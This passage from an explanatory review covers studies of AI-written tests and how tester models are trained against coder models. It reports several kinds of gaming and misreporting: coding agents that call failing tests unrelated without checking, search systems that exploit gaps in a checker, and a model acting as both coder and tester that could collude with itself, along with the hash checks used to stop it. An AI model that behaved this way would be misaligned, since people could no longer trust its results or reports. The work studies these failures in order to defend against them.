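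| When the patch passed the generated test | Patches | Failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| At the first attempt | 229 | 21.8% |
| After revision, with the test visible | 22 | 63.6% |
| After revision, with the test hidden | 18 | 72.2% |
| After revision, with the test and error details hidden | 14 | 57.1% |

In one case, the web framework Django displayed stored data with single quotation marks instead of the double ones that JSON requires. The generated test checked one small piece of valid data. The revised patch passed that test but left a blank placeholder wherever the data could not be converted to JSON. The hidden tests included such a case and required Django to show the original data.

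The difference between 22% and 64% probably exaggerates the effect of revision, because patches that fail at first are more likely to come from difficult tasks. Hiding the test made no clear difference, though the numbers are too small to conclude much. Revision produced a net gain of only five fixed problems. Eight revised patches passed the hidden tests, but one of them had already been right, and revision broke two others that had been right.

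Even good tests can miss mistakes. When the researchers showed Claude the developers' tests for the problem itself, 13 of the 223 patches that passed them broke something else in the project.

Revision worked much better in *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent that writes tests before code. It then revises both for up to ten rounds, so it can correct a bad test as well as a bad program. Yu and colleagues had it write 455 missing functions from eight Python projects without seeing the projects' own tests. With GPT-5-mini, the agent got 78% of the functions right. Simpler versions, including one that could not change its tests after the first draft, got at most 72%. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the full agent got 91% right.

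Most of the remaining wrong functions passed the agent's own tests. Some of these tests were valid but too weak to expose the mistake, while others expected the wrong output. Because most wrong functions passed, the likelihood ratio of a pass was below 2, even if every correct function passed. The tests helped the agent write better code but were poor evidence that a finished function was right. The agent rarely damaged correct code to satisfy a bad test or discarded a good test to save bad code; these cases made up 3% to 8% of the failures, depending on the model.

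### When the agent's final tests pass

More recent agents have the same problem on longer tasks. In *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten agents built on models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each added 73 features to existing software. Every feature had two to ten stages, each extending the agent's own earlier code. The agents could write and run any tests but never saw the results of the hidden tests.

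Agents finished about three-quarters of the stages with their own tests passing. According to the hidden tests, the new behaviour was right in 52.7% of those stages and in 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test. An agent's own tests therefore passed at the end of about 77% of the correct stages and 70% of the faulty ones, so the likelihood ratio of a pass was about 1.1. The gap in correctness is similar when agents are compared on the same stage of the same task (52.9% against 47.9%), so differences in difficulty do not explain the result.

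The final tests are probably such weak evidence partly because the agents had already used them to revise the code. An early test failure can help the agent find a real mistake, but by the end the agent has usually revised the code until every test passes.

When an agent's own tests passed, its code also met the hidden tests' requirements in 71.3% of stages that followed a correct stage, but in only 24.5% of those that followed a failed one. Across all stages, regardless of the agent's test results, the rates were nearly the same, at 70.2% and 22.6%. Nearly all of the difference between the two groups came from mistakes in the earlier code, which agents failed to notice in about 95% of the stages that followed a failure.

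Wang and colleagues looked at stages in which the agent's passing tests covered every requirement and the earlier code was sound, but a hidden test still failed. The requirements were usually clear enough to test. In a sample of 60, the specification explicitly stated the behaviour that the first failed check required in 34 cases, and implied it in another 12. The agents wrote tests for the right requirements, but these tests often used the wrong logic or missed a case.

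In 18% of failed stages, the hidden tests could not compile, often because the agent had misnamed something or left it out. The agent's own tests would not reveal this, because they use the same names as its code.

### Hiding the code from the tester

In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, the most successful tester started in a fresh session and could not see the code. Hiding the code seems to explain its success, because models that started in a fresh session but could still read the code did no better than those that continued in the original session.

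Reading the code is not always harmful, though. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three small web services five times each, along with its own tests. Fresh copies of the model then wrote further tests. The researchers compared the test suites by running them on versions of the services that each contained one of 46 planted errors.

| Who wrote the tests | Planted errors found |
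|---|---|
| The model that wrote the program | 85.1% |
| Fresh copy that saw only the specification | 90.6% |
| Fresh copy that also saw the program | 93.7% |
| Fresh copy that wrote tests from the specification first, then saw the program | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, following the same two steps | 85.1% |

Here the tester benefited from seeing the program, but every program the model had written was correct. Konstantinou and colleagues gave their models only faulty programs. In practice, whether a program is correct is unknown before testing. Writing the first tests from the specification alone, and not changing them after reading the program, keeps the program's mistakes out of those tests. Reading the program can then suggest further tests, though these may copy its mistakes.

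The fresh copy that followed both steps also received examples of small errors that its tests had missed, so some of its advantage came from this extra help. The copy that saw only the specification got no such examples, so the rise from 85.1% to 90.6% is a better estimate of what a fresh start adds. This advantage also varied by service, and on one of the three both found the same errors.

One service handled payments. Each payment request carried a key so that repeating the request would not charge the customer twice. The key had to belong to the customer and remain valid if they logged in again. The original model programmed this correctly but never tested it, so its tests missed a planted bug that tied the key to the login session. Fresh testers sometimes caught the bug. The original model's error was a gap in its tests, not a misunderstanding shared by its code and tests. Because the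 original programs were all correct, the study cannot show whether a fresh copy would notice such a misunderstanding.

The extra tests also led to false rejections. Even after Sion and April corrected a fault in their own testing software, the most thorough suite rejected the correct program in 8 of 15 runs. Only 0.7% of its tests were invalid, but a single invalid test is enough to reject a correct program.

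### Using a different model

Sion and April left open whether a tester also needs to be a different model, and then tried GPT-5.5 as the tester. GPT-5.5 found fewer planted errors than a fresh copy of Claude and no more than Claude's original tests. They point out that this comparison doesn't separate independence from skill, because GPT-5.5 may be more independent of Claude but worse at this kind of testing.

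In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how independently LLM-written programs fail. They had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five languages. Majority voting among groups of these programs gave about 43% of the benefit it would have given if the programs had failed independently, but less than 30% when one model had written the whole group.

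Using different models therefore helped, but five programs together raised the share of problems solved correctly only from 88% to 91%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt. If the same is true of tests, a copy of the proposer that is told to be more critical is unlikely to miss very different errors. Nogueira and colleagues also found that programs that failed on different inputs often contained the same underlying mistake, so comparing the inputs on which they fail can make them look more independent than they are.

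*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or an underlying architecture. If two models are equally good at writing tests, the better choice is therefore the one that shares neither with the model that wrote the code.

Models also share errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. However, some correlation is unavoidable when models forecast the same events, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. The human figures also come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

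Whether a different model makes a better tester depends on both its independence and its skill. Suppose a copy of the proposer cannot detect 30% of the proposer's mistakes but finds 90% of the rest in one round of testing, or 63% overall. A different model that cannot detect 15% but finds only 60% of the rest finds 51% overall. The copy is better for a single round, but the different model is better over many rounds. Testing can reduce the number of mistakes by at most a factor of 1/s, where s is the share the tester cannot detect, and this limit is 6.7 for the different model and 3.3 for the copy.

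Using both testers would catch more mistakes than using either alone, but would also produce more invalid tests. Only mistakes that neither tester can detect would be certain to escape. To estimate how many such mistakes there are, researchers would need to try both testers on mistakes the proposer had actually made, not planted ones.

### Running the test on a version known to be wrong

A test that also passes on the faulty program cannot show that a repair worked, so programmers often run a new test on the unrepaired code first and expect it to fail.

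Ahmed and colleagues built this check into their revision process, which accepted a result only if the test failed on the old code and passed on the new. Of the 22 patches accepted, 14 were still wrong. A test can meet this requirement without being able to distinguish the new patch from a correct one. In the Django case, the generated test could detect the wrong quotation marks and still miss what happened to data that was not valid JSON.

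Failing on the old code also doesn't show that a test is valid. A test that expects the wrong output may fail on that code too, and the agent can then change the program until it gives that output. To rule this out, the agent would need a version known to be right, which it does not have when repairing new software.

Running a test on the earlier code also helps when the test fails at the end. In FeatureArc, agents ended 367 stages with a failing test and dismissed the failure in 321 of them as unrelated to their changes or older than them. They had run the same test on the stage's starting code in only 23 of those cases. If the test had passed there, the agent would have known that its changes caused the failure.

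The equivalent in science is a control experiment. Before testing whether VAV1 regulates interleukin-2, a tester could apply the same method to a gene active in the same immune cells but known not to affect interleukin-2. If that gene passes, the method does not distinguish regulation from activity in the same cells. The tester could also try a gene known to regulate interleukin-2, which is the equivalent of a program known to be correct. If that gene fails, the method can miss real regulators. Biologists often have such genes, but a coding agent rarely has a correct program to compare with.

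### When an experiment supplies the answer

In these software studies, a model's incorrect code could pass the tests it wrote because the model also had to supply the expected outputs. In a laboratory, a measurement can reveal a mistake that both agents share, if they think to test for it.

This protection does not extend to the program that analyses the results. Suppose a machine leaves a blank whenever it fails to measure a sample, and an agent's program counts each blank as zero interleukin-2, which makes the average wrong. If the agent also writes the program's tests, it may set that wrong average as the correct answer. The tests will then pass, and the experiment will seem to support a false hypothesis even though the measurements are sound.

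A scientific hypothesis cannot be hidden from the tester, which needs it to design an experiment, but the proposer's reasoning and analysis program can be hidden. The tester could write its own program from a description of the experiment and compare the results. A disagreement would show that at least one of the programs is wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence that both are right, because both agents may have made the same mistake, such as treating blanks as zeros.

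## Code-A1 and CURE: training a tester against a coder

Most of the testers described so far were ready-made language models following instructions. Researchers can also train a model to write better tests, usually by reinforcement learning. The model writes several tests for the same problem, and a program gives each test a score, called its reward. Training then makes the model more likely to write tests like those that earned above-average rewards. If all the tests get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

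### Why simple rewards fail

In the coin problem from earlier, a program has to pay an amount with as few coins as possible. Suppose we have one correct program and two faulty ones, A and B. Program A always takes the largest coin that still fits. Program B compares all combinations that use each kind of coin at most once. The last two columns of the table show how three tests would score under two simple rewards.

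| Test | Correct program | Program A | Program B | One point if the correct program passes | One point per program that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial: pay 10 with coins worth 1, 5 and 10, expecting one coin | Passes | Passes | Passes | 1 | 0 |
| Invalid: the same payment, expecting two coins | Fails | Fails | Fails | 0 | 3 |
| Useful: pay 6 with coins worth 1, 3 and 4, expecting two coins | Passes | Fails | Fails | 1 | 2 |

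If tests earn a point whenever the correct program passes, a trivial test earns as much as a useful one. Trivial tests are easier to write, so the tester has no incentive to write anything else. If tests earn a point for every program that fails, an invalid test earns the most, and the tester can write one just by giving a wrong expected output.

A reward could require both that a reference solution pass the test and that a faulty program fail it, but a weak model seldom writes such a test. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this reward with a 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, and almost every test earned zero for a long time. They therefore split the training into two stages. The first stage rewarded any test that the reference solution passed. Once about 75% of the tests met that condition, a test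 also had to make a faulty program fail to earn a reward.

*ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a tester. A test earns points for a correct expected output, and it can earn separate points for breaking the program only if that expected output is correct. Once the tester can break a program, *ATGEN* replaces it with one that passes the tester's current test but still fails human-written tests. These programs come from another model's ordinary attempts at the problem, because deliberately planted bugs might teach the tester to find only artificial faults. After training, 37% of the tester's tests were valid and exposed the fault, compared with 16% for UTGen, an earlier system trained on a fixed set of examples. A version trained without the harder programs also did much better than earlier systems, so part of the gain comes from reinforcement learning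 itself.

### CURE: a reward based on known tests

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) describes CURE, which trains one model to write both programs and tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. CURE runs every program on these tests and on known tests, which come with the problem and have correct expected outputs. The results form a matrix with a row for each program and a column for each test. CURE treats a program as correct if it passes all the known tests and as faulty otherwise.

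The coder's reward is the number of known tests its program passes. The tester's reward is meant to produce tests on which correct programs score higher than faulty ones. Let p be the probability that a test is valid, a the probability that a faulty program passes a valid test, and b the probability that it passes an invalid one. A correct program passes every valid test and fails every invalid one, so its average lead over a faulty program, per test, is

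μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b.

If μ is positive and the results are independent, the probability that a correct program outscores a faulty one approaches 1 as the number of tests grows.

CURE uses each test's column of the matrix to estimate how much the test contributes to μ. If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of faulty programs that fail it. If any correct program fails, the reward is minus the number of faulty programs that pass. The useful test in the table would get a reward of 2, and the other two would get 0. A test whose expected answer is three coins for a payment of 6 with coins worth 1, 3 and 4 would get −1, because the correct program fails it and one faulty program, A, passes.

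The researchers trained models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on 4,500 contest problems. On average, the share of valid tests rose by 37.8 percentage points and the share of correct programs by 5.3. When the model used its own tests to choose among 16 of its programs, its success rate rose by 9.0 points.

They also trained a version that rewarded any test that all correct programs passed, and its tests were moderately weaker. Faulty programs passed 42.2% of its valid tests and 14.7% of its invalid ones, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% for CURE. If 70% of the tests are valid for both, μ is 0.36 for the simple reward and 0.42 for CURE's. By the researchers' formula, CURE would then need about a quarter fewer tests to be equally reliable.

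CURE needs no reference solution, but it depends on the known tests. Liang and colleagues give a similar example, PyTester, which writes tests from a description alone but was trained with rewards from a reference program. They warn against calling such a system "code-free".

The tester can also learn mistakes that the known tests miss. Suppose all the known tests for the coin problem use coins worth 1, 5 and 10. Program A passes them, so CURE treats it as correct. The useful test can then no longer earn a positive reward, because program A fails it. If every program that CURE treats as correct makes the same mistake as program A, the invalid test that expects three coins earns a point when program B fails it.

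The formula for μ also averages over all faulty programs. If the tester's tests never catch one of them, then for that program a is 1, μ cannot be positive, and more tests do not help.

### Code-A1: two models with opposed rewards

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains two models that start as copies of each other. The coder gets a higher reward when its programs pass more tests, and the tester gets a higher reward when those programs fail. The tester sees each program before writing its tests, so it can target that program's weaknesses.

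One problem asks for every set of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target, without listing any set twice. The coder's program passed all the tests supplied with the problem but could list the same set twice. The tester missed this mistake before training but exposed it afterward with lists such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1.

Code-A1 first runs each test on a reference solution. If the tester predicted the wrong output, the system replaces it with the correct one before using the test on the coder's program, so the error cannot mislead the coder. The test still counts as invalid when the system calculates the tester's reward.

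The tester's reward for a set of five tests is

R = α·Valid + (1 − α)·Adv.

Valid is the share of the tests that are valid. Adv measures how hard the new tests are compared with those in the Mistake Book, a store of tests that earlier programs failed. If the program passes a share h of the stored tests and a share n of the new ones, Adv is ½(h − n + 1). If the store has no tests for the problem, Adv is 1 − n.

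In the main experiments, α is 0.5. Suppose a program passes 60% of the stored tests. If the tester writes five valid tests and the program passes them all, the reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. If one of the five tests is invalid but the program passes only 20% of them after correction, the reward is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75, so the harder set earns more despite the invalid test.

The coder's reward is the average of h and n, so the coder cannot score well by passing the new tests while repeating old mistakes. A test leaves the store once programs have passed it often enough.

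### Self-collusion

The researchers use two models because they expect a single model in both roles to collude with itself, by writing easy tests that its own programs pass. Suppose one model tries to maximise the sum of both rewards, and there are no stored tests yet. If its program passes a share P of the tests and a share V of them are valid, the coder earns P and the tester earns ½V + ½(1 − P). The sum is

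½ + ½V + ½P.

The sum is highest when the tests are valid and the program passes them all, so the model gains nothing by looking for its own mistakes.

This calculation does not show that self-collusion happens in practice. Code-A1's training method credits each test only with its own reward, so a test gains nothing directly when the coder passes it. Wang and colleagues did not measure self-collusion either. To prevent it, they had the single model in their comparison write tests without seeing its own programs.

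Another safeguard, besides using separate models, is to score programs only on tests from the dataset. Xu and colleagues did this with one model that played both roles and could see the programs it was testing, so easy tests could not raise the coder's score. Their 7-billion-parameter model solved 37.0% of the contest problems in LiveCodeBench in one attempt, up from 28.6%.

### What made Code-A1 work

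The table shows the average score on three programming benchmarks for coders of three sizes, measured in billions of parameters. All three coders are small by current standards.

| Training | 1.5 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.21 | 60.84 | 68.35 |
| Tests supplied with the problems | 56.23 | 65.14 | 70.37 |
| One model in both roles | 55.88 | 64.67 | 70.39 |
| Code-A1 | 56.95 | 66.15 | 70.72 |

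Code-A1 had the highest average at every model size, but its lead over the supplied tests was at most about one point and shrank to 0.35 points for the largest model.

The researchers then removed parts of the system in experiments with the smallest model. The tester's score here is the percentage of its tests that were valid multiplied by the percentage of planted errors they caught, divided by 100.

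| Version | Coder | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 56.95 | 7.14 |
| Tester cannot see the program | 55.00 | 5.59 |
| Tester does not predict the expected output | 56.59 | 2.43 |
| No store of past failures | 55.78 | 6.99 |

When the tester could not see the program, the coder did worse than under the single model (55.88), which could not see its programs either. The advantage therefore seems to come from seeing the program, not from having two models. Without the stored failures, the coder adapted to the latest tests and repeated mistakes it had already corrected, a form of overfitting to the suite.

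The balance between validity and difficulty also mattered. With α at 0, validity added nothing to the reward, and the tester's score fell to 3.94. With α at 1, the tester wrote trivial tests from which the coder learned little.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a new coder on a fixed set of tests from the trained tester. It scored 56.75, almost as much as the coder trained against a tester that kept changing, so better tests alone could provide most of the benefit.

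Even after training, only about 37% of the largest tester's tests were valid. The invalid tests did little harm to the coder during training because the reference solution corrected their expected outputs. Without a reference solution, nearly two-thirds of the tester's tests could reject a correct program.

### Training without a reference solution

Some failures can be recognised without knowing the right answer. *ACE* (2026) describes a model that writes test inputs without expected outputs and is trained to favour inputs that make programs crash or run forever. With this method, the share of problems solved in one attempt was 3 to 7 percentage points higher than with earlier systems that check answers. The system also runs the programs on known tests. The generated inputs would never expose program A, which runs smoothly but gives the wrong answer.

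*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement in place of known answers. One model writes eight programs and eight tests for each problem. A selection rule then picks a group of programs that are probably correct, based on which tests each program passes. Every program in the group earns a reward. A test earns a reward if a program drawn at random from the group passes it, and more if it also detects errors planted in that program. *CoSPlay* (2026) applies a similar idea without training, estimating a test's reliability from the number of programs that pass it.

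Without known answers, ZeroCoder raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 34.7% to between 35.1% and 39.8%, depending on the selection rule, but choosing the best rule would have required known answers. Training only the coder, against tests from a tester that did not improve, lowered the score to 32.9%, or to 31.1% if the tests were fixed in advance.

The tests became better at catching errors, but not always more valid. Under the most successful rule, the average test on one benchmark caught 20.1% of planted errors, up from 6.2%, while the share of valid tests fell from 84.4% to 75.2%.

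Each selection rule assumes that programs and tests have a certain reliability. That reliability changes during training, so the rule may start to choose wrong programs more often, a problem Fan and colleagues call selector drift. They corrected it by adjusting the rule before every training step, using ten problems with known answers. This raised the score to 42.2%, compared with 43.2% for training with known answers to every problem. Without the reward for detecting planted errors, the adjusted system scored 35.3%.

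For comparison, Fan and colleagues added the same ten problems to the training material for the unadjusted rules, and these versions scored 35.0% to 37.4%. One of the rules had scored 39.8% without the extra problems, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

If most of the eight programs share a mistake and the tests expect the same wrong answers, the rule may choose those programs, and training then makes the mistake more common. As in the earlier coin example, a test can catch every planted error and still miss the shared one.

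### Co-cheating in search agents

*False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how such shared mistakes grow during training in Dr. Zero, a system that trains agents to answer questions by searching. One model reads a document and writes a question with an answer. Another model, the solver, attempts the question five times and later trains on the question writer's answers. The question writer gets the highest reward when exactly one attempt matches its answer, less when more match, and nothing when all or none do. This reward is meant to produce questions that are hard but answerable.

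Suppose the question writer misreads a document and writes that a bridge opened in 1931, when it opened in 1932. The solver trains on this answer. When a later question comes from the same document, the solver may answer 1931 and match the question writer's mistake. The match makes the question look answerable, so the question writer earns a reward. Chen and colleagues call this co-cheating, though it doesn't require intent.

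To measure this, the researchers saved the answers produced during training and later had GPT-6 Astra check them against the documents. The checks did not affect training. They then counted how often the solver and the question writer gave the same wrong answer. In the first of three rounds, the rate was 0.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.3% for a 9-billion-parameter one. By the third round, the rates were 6.1% and 8.8%. The larger solver's answers then matched the question writer's 75.2% of the time but were right only 68.9% of the time.

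The researchers first tried checking the question writer's answers before training on them. The same model answered each question three times with the document and three times without it, and the system kept the question only if the majority answers agreed. False agreement fell only slightly, to 5.7% and 7.2%. A model that tends to misread a document can misread it in every check.

Their main remedy, CrossFit, changes which solver scores the questions. It divides the documents into two halves and trains an additional solver on each. Each additional solver scores only questions from the half it wasn't trained on, so it has never learned the question writer's mistakes about those documents. The main solver still trains on all the documents. With CrossFit, false agreement fell to 3.0% and 3.7%.

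Changing the scoring also changed which questions the question writer later produced. To separate the two effects, the researchers had differently trained solvers answer the same 3,000 saved questions.

| Solver that scores the questions | False agreement, 4 billion | False agreement, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Original solver | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| Separate solver trained on the same documents | 6.4% | 8.7% |
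| Separate solver, questions divided at random | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Separate solver, questions divided by document | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Using a separate solver did not help if it had trained on the same documents. Splitting the questions at random helped only a little, because questions from one document could end up in both halves. This is strong evidence that the false agreement came from the solver's training data.

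CrossFit also produced better search agents. Across seven sets of questions, the smaller model averaged 48.8% with CrossFit and 40.0% without it, and the larger model averaged 51.2% with it and 42.8% without. CrossFit used 72% to 79% more compute, although a version that used less compute reduced false agreement almost as much on the saved questions.

Even with CrossFit, about 18% of the smaller model's accepted answers and 15% of the larger one's were wrong in the last round. Chen and colleagues note that the solvers may share errors from their training before Dr. Zero began.

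### What could replace the reference solution in science

A reference solution gives the right output for any input the tester generates, almost instantly and with very little compute. Scientists have no equivalent for an open question, but they do have hypotheses that earlier experiments have settled.

CURE's reward could work with control genes like those described earlier, some known to regulate interleukin-2 and others known not to. A tester's method would earn a point for each non-regulator it rejects, but only if all the known regulators pass. This scoring would be practical with existing data, but probably not in a laboratory. For each problem, CURE runs 16 programs against each of 16 generated tests, which would mean 256 experiments.

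Known cases may also be easier than new ones, since scientists discover strong effects first. A method that gets every known case right may still miss a weak regulator. A method would also lose a point for correctly identifying a regulator that earlier experiments had missed. Simulated data would avoid such wrong labels, but the tester would learn only about the errors that someone built into the simulation.

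The co-cheating results also suggest that if a proposer develops hypotheses from one laboratory's data, the tester that scores them should have learned from other laboratories' data. Splitting the hypotheses at random would not be enough, because the same faulty instrument could affect both groups. Even a split by laboratory would miss an error common to all the laboratories, such as a mislabelled cell line from a shared supplier.

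A new experiment can reveal such an error if it uses different cells. ZeroCoder's ten known problems suggest that a few reliable results might keep a cheaper measure accurate. But those problems came from the same collection as the training problems, whereas a handful of laboratory results may not represent the hypotheses a proposer produces next.

An experiment also cannot show that a test is valid. In the ZAP70 example, an accurate measurement could find no binding to the interleukin-2 pathway, and the tester could earn a reward for refuting the hypothesis even though regulation does not require such binding. In software, the reference solution would expose an invalid test by failing it, but in science someone has to judge whether the prediction follows from the hypothesis, or set rules for valid tests before the tester is rewarded for refutations.

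## DASES: a tester that builds new tests for each candidate

DASES sets such rules before testing begins. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Abyss Stare Back Adaptive Falsification for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, used it to search for a better loss function, the formula that measures how wrong a neural network's answers are during training. One agent proposes a loss function, and another generates new test images to expose its weaknesses.

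### How a search learns to pass a fixed evaluation

An automated search tries many candidates and keeps those that score best. Li and colleagues argue that if the tests never change, a strong enough search will find candidates that exploit peculiarities of the tests instead of solving the problem. This is the selection effect described earlier, and a more powerful search makes it worse. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) gives examples from AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite the best programs found so far. When a checking program tested a condition at only some points, AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited the gaps between those points.

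Li and colleagues also cite Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues (*Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*, 2026), who used AlphaEvolve to look for new activation functions, the simple formulas that a neural network applies to its internal values. They scored each function by training small networks on artificial data and testing them on a different range of inputs. For example, a network might be trained on inputs between 0 and 0.5 and tested on inputs between 0.5 and 1.

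Even this test, which was meant to measure generalisation, was a poor guide for the search. Of four new functions that the researchers examined closely, Turbulent had the lowest test error, less than a third of that of the standard function, ReLU, but it did poorly on every real dataset. GELU-Sinc-Perturbation did best overall on the real data, despite having the highest test error of the four. Turbulent used statistics of the whole batch of inputs, which probably reflected quirks of the artificial data.

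The real datasets served as a held-out test and exposed the problem. DASES instead changes the tests during the search.

### What the three agents may do

The proposer, called the Innovator, suggests a loss function and trains a network with it. The tester, the Abyss Falsifier, studies the training data and the candidate's results, then writes code that generates new test images. A third agent, the Mechanistic Causal Extractor, works out why the candidate failed and recommends the smallest change to the loss that might help. Li and colleagues do not name the AI models used for these roles.

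The proposer may edit only the loss function. The network's architecture, training data, training schedule and scoring code stay fixed. DASES computes a hash (a short code that changes if the content does) of every protected part before and after the main steps of each round. If any hash differs, DASES cancels the round. A proposer therefore can't raise its score by training for longer or rewriting the evaluation, but it can still fit the loss to the tests.

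DASES accepts a candidate only if four kinds of error all stay below limits set before the search, so no one can relax the limits for a favoured candidate. The paper does not report the limits, so readers cannot check how strict they were.

The goal is to do well in the worst valid environment. Suppose one loss produces a network that is right on 95% of ordinary images, 90% of blurred ones and 30% of those with swapped backgrounds. Another scores 70%, 68% and 65%. The first has the higher average, but DASES would prefer the second because its lowest score is 65%. In symbols, the aim is to choose the loss h that maximises

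min score(h, e), taken over all valid environments e.

No tester can try every valid environment, so the minimum is taken over only the ones it has built. One odd test can also decide the result. *RAISE* (2026) describes a similar search that started with the same worst-case goal but averaged over the hard cases, because a few outliers had made selection by the minimum unstable. Laboratory measurements would make this problem worse, because even a true hypothesis will probably fail one of many tests by chance.

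### Four kinds of test

Each image shows a circle, a square, a triangle or a polygon with at least five sides, and the network has to name the shape. In the training images, each shape usually appears on its own family of coloured and textured backgrounds, so a network can learn to recognise the background instead of the shape. The fixed validation images pair shapes with backgrounds in the same way, so such a network scores well on them too.

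| Kind of test | Example image | What DASES measures |
|---|---|---|
| Changed background | A circle on a background that usually goes with squares | How often the answer is wrong |
| Paired images | The same triangle, once filled in and once as an outline | How often the two answers differ |
| Worst group | A polygon drawn in very thin lines at the edge of the image | The error rate in the group with the most errors |
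| Combined difficulties | A blurred, partly hidden square on a circle's background | How often the answer is wrong |

The paired test would be useless alone, because a network that always answers "circle" gives both images the same answer.

### Keeping the tests valid

Each new image must preserve the meaning of the task, so the shape must still determine the label and a person must still be able to recognise the shape. The tester may change the background, but it must not hide so much of a pentagon that it could be a square.

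The tester's code draws the images, so the original shape is known, but it may not be recognisable after blurring, cropping and covering. A numerical limit on the changes may not prevent this, as Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They attacked an image classifier by changing each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps, a standard limit meant to keep the label correct. The classifier got 2,629 of the 10,000 altered images wrong. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 then tried to classify those 2,629 images, and by the study's criteria 727 no longer fitted their labels. Some clearly showed a different object. Excluding the invalid images raised the classifier's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The panel was small, so these figures are approximate.

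Invalid tests also become a bigger problem as candidates improve. Suppose 2% of test images have the wrong label and a network recognises the shapes in all of them correctly, so each one counts as a failure. If the network gets 5% of the other images wrong, invalid tests make up 29% of its apparent failures. At 1%, they make up 67%. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) shows that repeatedly collecting a model's failures can fill a test suite with mislabelled cases in this way. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes a possible remedy. Over 20 rounds, people wrote examples to fool a language model, other people checked the labels, and the researchers discarded examples on which the labellers disagreed too much.

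In biology, the tester would need an equivalent rule. The hypothesis that VAV1 regulates interleukin-2 in human immune cells should hold if the donor or the measuring method changes, so changing either would be a valid test. Testing it in neurons would not be valid, because the hypothesis is only about immune cells. Some cases are harder to judge, such as immune cells grown in a dish for years, and no drawing program can settle them.

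### The search, round by round

The proposer tried 18 losses, and the tester expanded the suite five times, keeping the earlier tests each time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each main step, on the fixed validation images and on the tester's current suite.

| Step | Validation | Test suite |
|---|---|---|
| First custom loss | 76.6% | 14.5% |
| Second custom loss | 78.9% | 17.2% |
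| Tester adds neutral backgrounds | 78.9% | 15.1% |
| Loss that penalises shortcuts | 84.6% | 23.9% |
| Tester adds harder background swaps | 84.6% | 20.7% |
| Cross-entropy | 94.2% | 43.8% |
| Tester adds variations in how shapes look | 94.2% | 31.6% |
| Cross-entropy with L2 | 94.6% | 46.3% |
| Tester combines several difficulties | 94.6% | 36.5% |
| Final loss, FNG-CE | 93.8% | 54.4% |
| Tester adds remaining edge cases | 93.8% | 54.3% |

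Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, penalises a network for giving the correct answer a low probability. Networks trained with it performed better on changed backgrounds than those trained with the earlier custom losses, so the tester looked for other cues the network might be using. In the training images, the object usually stood out, and the amount of filled area or edge could hint at its shape. The tester removed these hints with outlines, low contrast and shapes of equal area, and the score fell from 43.8% to 31.6%.

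L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights (the numbers a network adjusts during training), raised the score on the new suite to 46.3%. The tester then combined difficulties that had mostly appeared one at a time in training, and the score fell to 36.5%. The proposer tried eight more losses before FNG-CE reached 54.4%, and the tester's last additions lowered that by only 0.1 points.

The validation scores did not reveal these weaknesses, and they were higher for the wrong candidate. Cross-entropy with L2 scored 94.6% on validation and FNG-CE scored 93.8%, but FNG-CE scored 17.9 points higher on the suite of combined difficulties.

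### What the final loss does

FNG-CE adds three penalties to cross-entropy. The first keeps the length of the feature vector, the list of numbers the network uses to summarise each image, close to a fixed value. This discourages the network from becoming more confident by scaling up the features without describing the image any better. The last layer turns the features into a score for each shape, so doubling every feature also doubles the gaps between the scores. With two possible answers, doubling the gap from 1 to 2 raises the leading answer's probability from 73% to 88%.

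The second penalty pushes the features to be uncorrelated and to vary by similar amounts, so the network does not record the same information several times. The third is an L2 penalty on the last layer's weights. Without it, the network could get around the first penalty by enlarging those weights instead of the features.

Each idea has precedents. *Ring loss* (2018) controlled feature length in face recognition, and *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations* (2015) penalised correlated features. Li and colleagues acknowledge that not all the ingredients are new, but claim that this combination was the first to meet all the limits. On the suite of combined difficulties, controlling feature length alone gave 47.6%, and reducing correlations alone gave 46.7%. Using both gave 51.4%, and adding the L2 penalty raised this to 54.4%.

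### Problems with the published figures

Li and colleagues label this search the "Predicted" trajectory in the caption of the table that reports it. They discuss the numbers as results, so the word may be left over from a draft, but it leaves doubt about whether they measured all the numbers. They also refer to a "Table X" and an "Appendix XA", and promise further comparisons that the appendix does not contain.

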